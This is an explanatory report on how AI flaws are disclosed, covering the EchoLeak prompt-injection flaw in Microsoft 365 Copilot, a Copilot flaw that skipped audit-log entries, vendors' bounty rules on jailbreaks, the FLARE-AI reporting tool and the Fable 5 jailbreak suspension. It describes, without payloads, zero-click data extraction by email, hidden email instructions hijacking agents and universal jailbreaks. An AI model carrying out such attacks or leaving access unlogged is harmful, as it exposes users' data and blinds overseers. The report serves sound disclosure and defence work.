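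In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other Office programs. The flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, let an outsider extract a company's internal data by emailing an employee, who did not have to click anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the two companies handled it.

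Aim reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reports about all of the company's products. Microsoft attempted a first fix in April. It reserved a CVE identifier on 9 April, according to the official record reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). In May, Microsoft found related security problems, and Aim held back its research until Microsoft had dealt with them, then published on 11 June. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft issued an advisory the same day, telling customers that it had patched its servers and that they did not need to do anything.

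The process took at least 131 days, compared with the default limits of 45 days at CERT/CC and 90 at Google's Project Zero. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, called five months "on the (very) high side". He said the delay was partly because the flaw was new, so it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

A 90-day limit would have expired in April or on 1 May, around the time of the first fix. Publishing then could have given attackers a working method before the repair was complete, so Aim had good reason to wait. But the delay meant that for five months companies could not decide for themselves whether to keep Copilot connected to their email.

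Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, and CISA's entry in the CVE record, dated 14 June, lists no known exploitation. Customers have little way of checking this. Even experts can disagree about how serious a flaw is. Microsoft rated this one 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Gruss thought other companies' AI agents might have similar weaknesses. Aim appears to have relied mainly on publication to alert those companies, so they too had to wait until June.

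### What customers hear about a fix on the server

A CVE record for installed software normally lists the affected versions so customers can check whether they have one. In the EchoLeak record, Microsoft put only a dash in the version field and marked the product as an exclusively hosted service. Customers can learn from the record that the flaw existed, but it gives them nothing to install or check.

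Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that cloud companies used to keep quiet about vulnerabilities they had fixed unless customers needed to act. Microsoft announced that it would now issue CVEs for all critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services. New CVE programme rules encouraged this change by recommending a public CVE if a vulnerability could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. Microsoft also added a label showing whether customers need to act, so that those who don't want to read about completed fixes can filter them out.

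Microsoft's policy covers only critical flaws. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes what happened to a less severe one. Its author, Zack Korman, is chief technology officer of the company, which sells security training. On 4 July 2025, he noticed that Copilot could summarise a file without leaving an entry in the audit log, the record of who has opened which files. Users could cause this deliberately with a simple request, but it also happened by chance.

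Korman reported the flaw immediately. On 7 July, Microsoft changed the status of the report to "reproducing". By 10 July Copilot was behaving differently, although the status still did not show that anyone had begun a fix. When Korman asked about this, Microsoft changed the status to "develop" without explanation. On 2 August it said that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that Korman could publish from 18 August.

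Microsoft declined to issue a CVE. It first told Korman it issued CVEs only when customers had to act, which contradicted its 2024 policy. After Korman pointed this out, Microsoft said it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical".

| | EchoLeak | Audit log flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Microsoft | January 2025 | 4 July 2025 |
| First change to Copilot | April | By 10 July |
| Full fix | By 11 June | Scheduled for 17 August |
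| Microsoft's rating | Critical | Important |
| CVE | Published 11 June | None |
| Microsoft's notice to customers | Advisory on 11 June | No plans for one, as of 14 August |

Microsoft fixed the audit log flaw in about a third of the time it took to fix EchoLeak, but told customers less about it. The fix could not restore entries that were already missing. A hospital that must account for access to patient files, or a company investigating a former employee, would need to know that its log might be incomplete. The CVE rules mention this sort of risk assessment, so Korman's case for a CVE is strong, even though Microsoft's final explanation was consistent with its own policy.

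This is the finder's account. Korman reports later learning that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. If so, customers had been relying on faulty logs for at least a year. heise online's *Microsoft's Copilot falsified access logs for months* also covered the case, and AI Incident Database's *Report 6238* (2025) reproduces Korman's article. Customers looking for past flaws in a hosted product should therefore search incident databases and the press as well as the CVE list.

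### Where AI flaws depart from software bugs

The two Copilot flaws fit the procedures for software vulnerabilities fairly well, because nobody disputes that an assistant should keep data private and record which files it opens. Many other AI flaws are harder to prove, fix or even define.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that people expect a model to make some mistakes. A vendor learns very little from a report that a spam filter missed one email, but an easy way to get past the filter is well worth reporting. Some outputs are so harmful that even a single case is worth reporting.

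In less clear-cut cases, a report needs a failure rate. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in 2% of its answers to a question. An analyst who tries the question 20 times has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no bad answers, and might close the report as not reproducible. The analyst would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A finder can prevent this by reporting the exact prompt and settings along with the failure rate, for example six failures in 300 attempts.

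Someone who wants to show that a model is politically biased could submit only the answers that support the accusation. Cattell and colleagues note that a vendor can also mistakenly reject a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody outside the company can check.

A programmer can often correct a software bug by changing the faulty code, but the vendor of an AI model may have to retrain the model, change its design or narrow its stated purpose. Adding a classifier to block the known attack is quicker, but it may only make the attack succeed less often. To show how well such a fix worked, the vendor would need to report the attack's success rate before and after, including on new variants. Microsoft described its EchoLeak update as a mitigation. Gruss said that a lasting solution would require a redesign, because AI agents process trusted instructions and untrusted material together.

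Hosting makes fixes harder to verify, because the finder can no longer demonstrate the flaw once the vendor changes the model. The flaw may also return in a later version. Cattell and colleagues therefore want vendors to keep the examples from each accepted report and rerun them regularly. This would take few resources, and customers could reasonably ask whether their vendor does it.

### Judging a report against the model's own card

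Cattell and colleagues also proposed a way to decide whether unwanted behaviour counts as a flaw. The vendor would expand its model or system card to state what the system is for, how well it should perform and which known problems the vendor cannot or will not fix within a year. A finder would then submit the inputs, the unwanted outputs and an argument that those outputs conflict with the card.

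The vendor would first check that the examples support the claim and then decide whether the behaviour falls within the card's scope and conflicts with its stated purpose. If the vendor rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could look at the vendor's confidential data and settle the dispute without making that data public.

This would make system cards much more useful to customers, who could hold vendors to the claims in them. Like SB 53, it would also give vendors a reason to promise less. Cattell and colleagues try to limit this with a "common use" clause. If enough people used a model for something its card did not mention, such as medical advice, flaws in that use would become reportable too.

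The organisers of a red-teaming event at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference tested this approach. Participants received detailed model cards and submitted statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. The test showed that the procedure can work at an event where everyone has agreed to the rules. Vendors have less reason to accept a panel that could overrule them on a product they already sell.

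### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Finders also have to decide whether to tell the vendor before they tell the public. Transluce, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sets out how it makes that choice in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026.

Transluce defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible, well-defined weakness that is widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also meaningfully help malicious people cause concrete harm soon, and have a specific technical fix that the developer could feasibly make. Most jailbreaks do not qualify, but universal ones do, as do severe weaknesses in safeguards against cyberattacks or biological weapons.

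Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first. If the system is already public, Transluce will generally publish within 60 days of telling the developer, but it may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness. For a flaw like EchoLeak, the 60 days would have passed before Microsoft's first fix, and Transluce would have had to decide whether Microsoft's efforts justified an extension.

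Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of behavioural flaws, such as flattery, deception, manipulation, hate speech and poor responses to users with mental health problems. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. For example, if a chatbot encourages delusions, publishing the flaw immediately could help people choose a safer product and would do little to help attackers.

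The distinction is sensible, but because a security vulnerability must have a feasible fix, the definition oddly excludes attacks that nobody knows how to stop, however dangerous. Advance notice of those attacks is therefore optional. Transluce partly makes up for this with an exception that lets it withhold details likely to do more harm than good.

Other exceptions affect what customers will learn. Transluce may withhold some attack prompts so it can later test whether the vendor has really fixed the flaw. It may give no advance notice to a developer that offers no safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against researchers. When a developer gives it privileged access, a non-disclosure agreement may prevent it from following the policy at all.

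### A standard report and a central desk

A finder who discovers a flaw in several vendors' models may have to repeat the whole process with each one. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals to address this and other problems. Longpre and Appel summarised the paper in their call for reform.

They proposed a standard flaw report and rules of engagement for researchers. The report would list the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the failure rate, the policy the flaw violates, and tags to help the vendor set priorities.

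Vendors would widen their disclosure programmes beyond security and offer safe harbour to researchers unless there was evidence that the researchers had broken the rules. Longpre and Appel add that finders should be able to report anonymously and stay in contact with the vendor while it reproduces and fixes the flaw.

The boldest proposal was for an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive reports and pass them to everyone who might need to act, including model developers, companies that host models and makers of apps built on them. For sensitive flaws, it would set the publication date and consider requests for more time. The centre would help most when a hosted model is built into other companies' products, because the finder may not know which products contain it. Vendors would need to trust the centre with unfixed flaws and accept its deadlines, and the proposal includes no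 way to compel them.

### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an open-source attempt to build part of this system. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, including forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, government and university coordinators, and public databases of AI incidents. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They found five problems and designed FLARE-AI to address them.

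| Problem | Finding from the survey and consultations | FLARE-AI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find and poorly explained | Many researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels; three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports | A page listing 15 reporting systems and when to use each |
| Scope is unclear and categories don't match | Some systems take only vulnerabilities, others only incidents | Accepts every kind of flaw |
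| Forms ask for different information | Between 7 and 53 fields; most do not ask specifically for the model version or how the user reached it | Six required fields, and a longer optional path of up to 30 |
| Recipients rarely share reports | Little evidence that developers share reports with competitors | One machine-readable report for many recipients |
| Guidance on illegal material is missing | One of the 12 systems gave guidance on child sexual abuse material | Directs people to the authorities and does not accept the material |

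The researchers consulted the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since.

A report goes through eight steps. In the first, the reporter answers three yes-or-no questions on a form about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and shows where to report it, since possessing or sending it may be a crime. The other two answers determine whether the report concerns a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions come next.

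In the second step, the reporter gives contact information and identifies the affected system. The six required items are an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. Optional fields cover evidence, steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical measurements and any plans to publish. In the eighth step, the reporter downloads the finished report and chooses recipients from a list based on the earlier answers. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports on a server, which reduces the risk of someone stealing a collection of reports on unfixed flaws.

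The short form is a compromise between security researchers, who warned that long forms would discourage people from reporting, and the vendors who receive reports, who wanted more detail. As a result, a report can be valid without a failure rate or steps to reproduce the flaw, both of which the 2025 proposal had treated as important. A vendor that receives such a report will probably have to write back for more information.

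CERT/CC does much of the coordination. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform on which CERT/CC manages vulnerability cases. Specialists from CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team review each report. If a flaw warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on the model. They can also issue CVE identifiers and publish vulnerability notes. People can also report directly through VINCE, anonymously if they wish, though CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* cautions that anonymity limits their part in discussions of the case.

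This gives FLARE-AI some of the functions of the proposed coordination centre, through an organisation with decades of experience with software. However, nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues improved the form using comments from security researchers, who tried early versions with real flaws they had found. They left a comparison with existing systems to future work.

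FLARE-AI launched as a demo that automatically delivers flaw reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 1 July 2026). For other organisations, it produces a list of suggested recipients and a file to download, and the finder still has to send the report and ask for confirmation that it arrived. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. FLARE-AI saves some of that work by preparing the report.

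## Which flaws do vendors accept reports of, and on what terms?

Every disclosure programme has a scope, the list of products and kinds of flaw it covers. Someone who reports a flaw outside that scope may get no payment, no legal protection and no reply. Scopes vary widely among AI vendors, and many exclude jailbreaks and invented facts, two of the best-known failings of language models.

### What 264 vendors' policies cover

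*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) is the first systematic survey of how these policies treat AI flaws. It covers 264 distinct vendors from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. For each vendor, the researchers searched the web and checked three bug bounty platforms, the company's own site and the standard file where companies post instructions for reporting flaws.

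The study found no channel for security reports at 96 of the companies (36%), not even an email address. Another 21 offered only an email address or similar contact. About 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme and 40% ran a bug bounty. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that make models did better than the rest, with only 8% lacking a channel and 48% mentioning AI. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

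The acceptance rates for particular flaws come from far fewer companies because Piao and colleagues counted only policies that specify whether that type of flaw is in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it | Share accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
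| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives an acceptance rate of 17% for hallucinations, which is one acceptance divided by six exclusions. Its conclusion gives 14%, which is one policy out of seven. With numbers this small, one vendor changing its policy would move most of these rates by several points, so the raw counts are more informative. Of 264 vendors, three said in their policies that they accept reports of jailbreaks.

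A vendor may accept reports of a flaw that its policy does not mention. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention AI flaws, but the company had fixed one in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code on the user's machine. A finder could not have known in advance that Cursor would accept such a report.

Vendors are much more willing to accept reports of prompt injection than of jailbreaks, because prompt injection looks more like an ordinary attack, in which an outsider harms an innocent user. In a jailbreak, the user breaks the rules. Google said it excluded jailbreaks partly because one only "impacts a user's own session". That is reasonable when someone coaxes a chatbot into swearing, but it is a poor reason when the answer explains how to make a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the conversation.

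Some vendors gave other reasons, saying that the behaviour was expected, that it had no demonstrable security impact, or that they could not reproduce it reliably. Piao and colleagues compare these flaws to a spell-checker correcting the spelling in an abusive letter, which nobody could report as a bug. People expect more of a language model, but vendors have not agreed on how much more they are obliged to provide.

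Few vendor policies treat discrimination and toxic content, or misinformation, as reportable flaws, though these categories accounted for 26% and 15% respectively of the 319 incidents involving vendors in the sample. The incidents come largely from press reports, which cover visible failures more than less visible security breaches, so their true shares may be smaller.

### Three postures

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three groups. The 46 "proactive" vendors tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of these encourage reports and explain what they want, 29 add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and eight refuse AI reports in the main programme but give another address for them. The 115 "silent" vendors accept reports but have not updated their own policies to cover AI. The 103 "restrictive" vendors are the 96 with no channel and seven that explicitly refuse AI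 reports.

"Proactive" describes how clear a vendor is more than how much it accepts. Google and Meta both actively encourage AI reports but exclude jailbreaks.

Vendors that don't say which flaws they accept reports of matter most to customers who buy an application built on another company's model, because many of these vendors make such applications. An employee who discovers that a purchased assistant leaks documents may find a security address, but nothing to say whether the vendor accepts reports of that flaw or will pass them to the company that supplies the model.

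The survey ends in August 2025. The largest vendors have since changed their programmes a good deal, though less for jailbreaks than for other flaws.

### OpenAI's three bounties

OpenAI runs separate bounties for security, safety and biology. The security bounty covers conventional vulnerabilities, such as a way into another customer's account. OpenAI's July 2024 rules excluded jailbreaks, hallucinations and requests for malicious code. OpenAI said that model safety problems are not individual bugs it can fix directly, and asked people to report them through a feedback form.

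OpenAI (2026) partly relaxed that position on 25 March, when it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The programme accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent or extract the user's sensitive information. It also covers other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account bans and similar controls. Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI may still reward a report of a flaw outside the list if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy.

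A prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify. This threshold makes reports easy to check, since an analyst who tries a qualifying attack five times has at least a 97% chance of seeing it succeed. But it also excludes some attacks that would worry a customer. If an attack works one time in ten, an attacker who sends it to 1,000 people with vulnerable agents can expect about 100 successes.

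The safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn, a journalist at the technology news site DIGIT, while the security bounty pays up to $100,000.

In November OpenAI raised its rewards for security vulnerabilities. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the middle of the range for a medium, high or critical finding is now, on average, over four times what it was. A critical vulnerability in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or the API can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The maximum for exceptional findings was already $100,000, so the change mainly raises rewards for more ordinary ones. Bonuses for good reports and for researchers' past contributions can bring the maximum to $172,000.

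None of this money is for reports of jailbreaks or false answers. The increase also widened the gap between rewards for security and safety work. Researchers now have more reason to look for security flaws in OpenAI's servers than for ways to hijack its agents, unless the hijack also counts as a security vulnerability.

The third bounty does cover jailbreaks, but only universal ones in biology. In spring, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a standing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal what they learn.

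### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic began paying outsiders for jailbreaks earlier than most. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported rewards of up to $15,000. Michael Sellitto, the company's head of global affairs, said then that developers' bounties had not focused on jailbreaks and that many specifically excluded them. He added that people broadly recognised that every deployed model could be jailbroken to some extent. In a later round, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic invited researchers to attack classifiers before deploying them. By 2025 the top reward was $25,000.

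Anthropic now runs a continuing programme for that work, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which takes applications at any time and, like OpenAI's biology bounty, requires an NDA. Conventional vulnerabilities go to a separate paid bounty, which has replaced Anthropic's unpaid disclosure programme. Anthropic will not pay for a security report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the problem.

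In summer 2026, after a dispute with the US government over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a further programme for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing but is far more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other vendors whose models have the same weakness.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

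Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the other three companies, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content from their disclosure programmes. Those programmes focus on problems such as stolen company data, broken logins and access to other people's accounts.

Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but gets no acknowledgement and cannot follow what happens next. A second form is for legal complaints about an answer and carries a warning that submitting one does not guarantee action. Both forms cover a particular answer, and neither has a place to describe a method that works on hundreds of questions.

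SpaceXAI tells finders to report model problems to a safety email address. Piao and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta's policy excluded AI flaws that Meta could not reproduce consistently.

The table lists the main terms as of December 2026 and gives dates for older ones. A dash marks a point that a researcher should settle with the vendor before testing.

| Programme | What it accepts | Payment | Who may take part | Confidentiality and publication | Safe harbour |
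|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security vulnerabilities | Up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone | Secret until OpenAI authorises release, with a target of 90 days (2024 rules) | Yes, for those who follow the rules (2024 rules) |
| OpenAI, safety | Prompt injection, harmful acts by agents, some leaks and account abuse | Up to $7,500 | Anyone may apply | – | – |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA covers all findings; publication needs consent | – |
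| Anthropic, security | Security vulnerabilities | Yes | Users of the HackerOne platform | – | HackerOne's standard promise covered the earlier unpaid programme |
| Anthropic, model safety | Jailbreaks, mainly on weapons | Up to $25,000 (2025) | Accepted applicants | NDA continues after a fix; publication needs consent | – |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber | Jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks | No | Anyone | No NDA; publication once timing is agreed | – |
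| Google | Security flaws, but no jailbreaks | Yes | Anyone | – | – |
| Meta | Security flaws, but no jailbreaks | Yes | Anyone | – | – |
| SpaceXAI | Security flaws; model problems go to an email address | Yes, but not for model problems | Anyone | – | – |

A customer can use the table to work out where to report a problem. Suppose a hospital uses an OpenAI agent to sort its email. If the agent shows one hospital's messages to another, the report belongs in the security bounty. If a hidden instruction in an email reliably makes the agent forward patient records, it belongs in the safety bounty. OpenAI may move reports between the two, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, so choosing the wrong one need not matter. If the agent invents a drug dose, which may be the most dangerous of the three flaws for a patient, neither bounty is likely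 to pay, and the hospital would have to use a feedback form or its own contact at the company.

### The case against the present terms

Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and has reported jailbreaks to vendors. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Both have first-hand experience of this kind of testing, and both would benefit from some of the changes they want, such as more paid programmes and public credit for finders.

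Their first complaint is that there are too few reporting routes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address at xAI (now SpaceXAI), with screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. This is a single case, and somebody at the company may have read the email and acted on it. But a finder who hears nothing more cannot tell whether to wait, try again or warn somebody else.

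Even with contacts at many of the developers, Gleave finds that these companies listen but dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable for fixing it and do not promise to act.

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a public form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information on biological threats. The article's claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to send a weapons-related jailbreak directly to a developer is therefore overstated. The form is an alternative to the NDA programme while it remains open. The criticism is much stronger against the three vendors that exclude jailbreaks altogether.

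The second and best-supported complaint is about confidentiality. OpenAI's biology bounty puts "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under NDA. Anthropic's jailbreak programme forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. Neither company promises to lift these restrictions eventually. An NDA with no end date removes the pressure to act quickly that a coordinated disclosure deadline puts on a vendor.

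NDAs may also stop participants from telling other vendors about a jailbreak that works on their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements do not clearly allow such warnings. Yet under its own policy on security vulnerabilities, Anthropic was asking finders in December 2025 to send separate reports to every affected AI company. Vendors can pass on the warning themselves, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nobody outside the Forum knows how much members use it, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish figures.

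The third complaint is that vendors decide for themselves how serious a jailbreak is, often by criteria they do not publish. They also have a motive to underrate it, because a company that advertises how well its model resisted outside testers has to drop that claim when it accepts a universal jailbreak. OpenAI publishes the basic test for its biology bounty, but a finder cannot see how it marks the answers to the five questions, and awards for partial success are at its discretion.

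Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that fear of lawsuits discourages vendors from acknowledging reports, because a written record that they knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. Legal scholars have raised the same concern. The motive is plausible, but the article gives no evidence that it explains xAI's silence, and outsiders could not tell whether the cause was instead a shortage of staff to answer reports.

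### The vendors' side

Google argues that bounties are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", whereas a bounty suits a bug that an engineer can find and repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples.

Both are right about different things. No vendor knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak, and paying for each new phrase that gets through would be expensive and endless. But a vendor can quickly block a particular method once it learns of it. OpenAI and Anthropic limit the cost by paying only for universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous subjects. Google could do the same without claiming to have solved the wider problem. It could also accept such reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does for cyberattacks, so Google's objection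 to bounties does not justify having no proper channel.

The argument for secrecy is stronger. If a finder publishes a working jailbreak for biological weapons, anyone can use it until the vendor blocks it, and other companies' models may stay vulnerable for longer. The answers that prove the jailbreak works may themselves be dangerous, and they remain so after the fix, whereas an old attack on software is useless once that software is patched.

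Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept most of this. They would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers, but would allow finders to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They would also add exceptions for telling governments and other affected vendors. This seems the better balance. A statement such as "I found a universal jailbreak in March and the vendor blocked it in May" gives an attacker almost no help, and customers would learn something from it that they can't learn today.

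They also contrast Anthropic's strict terms for weapons with its open terms for cyberattacks, and attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the cyber programme followed the government's intervention over Fable 5. The timing supports this explanation. But a weapon recipe differs enough from a software flaw to justify somewhat stricter rules for biology even without that pressure. That difference does not justify keeping a jailbreak's existence secret after Anthropic has fixed it.

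Strict terms may also deter the researchers that bounty programmes depend on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News commenter with relevant expertise who thought an NDA was a lot to ask. Others publish flaws on social media, where they get credit at once and the vendor finds out when everyone else does. A few comments cannot show how many researchers are deterred.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave eventually want an independent body much like the coordination centre that Longpre and colleagues proposed. This body would also grade jailbreaks and pay finders with money from the vendors. They see FLARE-AI as a first step. Their more immediate requests include published grading criteria and programmes that stay open all year. OpenAI had met part of the second request a few weeks before their article appeared, by making its biology bounty permanent.

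### What safe harbour covers

In its 2024 rules, OpenAI authorised testing that followed its policy and promised to protect the researchers who did it, an arrangement known as safe harbour. In return, researchers had to use their own accounts, test only systems in scope, avoid damage, and stop and report at once if they came across other people's data. They also had to keep the details secret until OpenAI authorised their release. Publishing without that permission would have broken a condition for protection, even if OpenAI had missed its 90-day target for giving it.

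The promise binds only the vendor that makes it, so it cannot stop a prosecutor, or another company whose systems the test touches, from taking legal action. This matters more now that agents work across many services. Through its safety bounty, OpenAI accepts reports of flaws involving MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools), but it tells testers to obey the terms of any third party involved.

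Jailbreak research is the hardest case. A security researcher can often look for a hole in a login page without breaking the usage policy, but someone testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent has to make a request the policy forbids. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect researchers from lawsuits (a legal safe harbour) and from losing their accounts (a technical safe harbour). The technical safe harbour matters in practice because automated systems that look for misuse detect the forbidden request but not the reason for it, so a researcher can be banned before writing the report.

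Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI's rules of July 2024 extended safe harbour to research on model problems, even though the bounty would not pay for them, and gave the disclosure policy precedence over any conflicting agreement. On a natural reading, that protects a careful jailbreak researcher from the usage policy. In the 2025 survey, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had a safe harbour clause, against 18% of the rest. In total, roughly 54 of the 264 vendors had one, or about one in five.

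HackerOne, the platform that hosts Anthropic's bounties, now records two safe harbours, a general "gold standard" one and a separate one for AI research. Its entry for Anthropic's closed unpaid programme lists the general one but leaves the AI research field empty. A researcher could not rely on the empty field as a promise of protection, though it does not amount to a refusal.

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave still thought that researchers might not feel safe. If a vendor offers safe harbour through its security programme but excludes jailbreaks from that programme, it is unclear whether the safe harbour covers jailbreak testing. The vendor could remove the doubt with one sentence saying that good-faith jailbreak testing does not breach its usage policy, whether or not the finding earns a reward. Until the vendor says so, a company that wants to test a hosted model before buying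 it should get written permission that names the accounts it will use.

This uncertainty also affects who hears about flaws first. Transluce, for example, reserves the right to give no advance notice to a developer that offers no safe harbour, so that developer may first learn of a flaw from the news.

### The Summer 2026 Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has graded AI developers with a panel of outside experts since 2024. Its Summer 2026 Safety Index looked at each company's approach to responsible disclosure and bug bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got C+ for risk assessment, Meta got D+ and SpaceXAI got D-. The index's description of a C+ includes "little external input".

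These risk assessment grades cover how well a company tests its own models as well as how it handles disclosure. That probably helps to explain why Google DeepMind, which excludes jailbreaks from its programme, got the same grade as two companies that pay for jailbreak reports. SpaceXAI's low grade is consistent with Barton-Cooper's experience, but it could equally reflect weak internal testing. A customer comparing vendors on disclosure will learn more from checking how each programme's rules treat the flaw they most fear than from the grades.

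## Who decides how serious a reported jailbreak is?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a reported jailbreak. Officials thought the jailbreak threatened national security, and Anthropic thought it was minor. They had no accepted severity scale or neutral third party to settle the disagreement, and customers went without the model for almost three weeks.

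### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had told the government the date several times and heard no objection. Researchers at Amazon then found that wording an ordinary programming request in a certain way made the model reveal security weaknesses in software they gave it.

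It is unclear why Amazon was testing the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's opinion. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Claude through its cloud service, so it stood to lose from a suspension.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about its findings. At least five other companies had also called by Friday morning, and officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to Axios' source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a national security threat but gave no details.

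A formal directive that arrived at 5:21 p.m. used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. President Trump had approved the restriction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m. The US government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

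Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to every leading vendor would essentially halt new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

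On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working with the government. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the extra blocking as part of Anthropic's agreement with the government.

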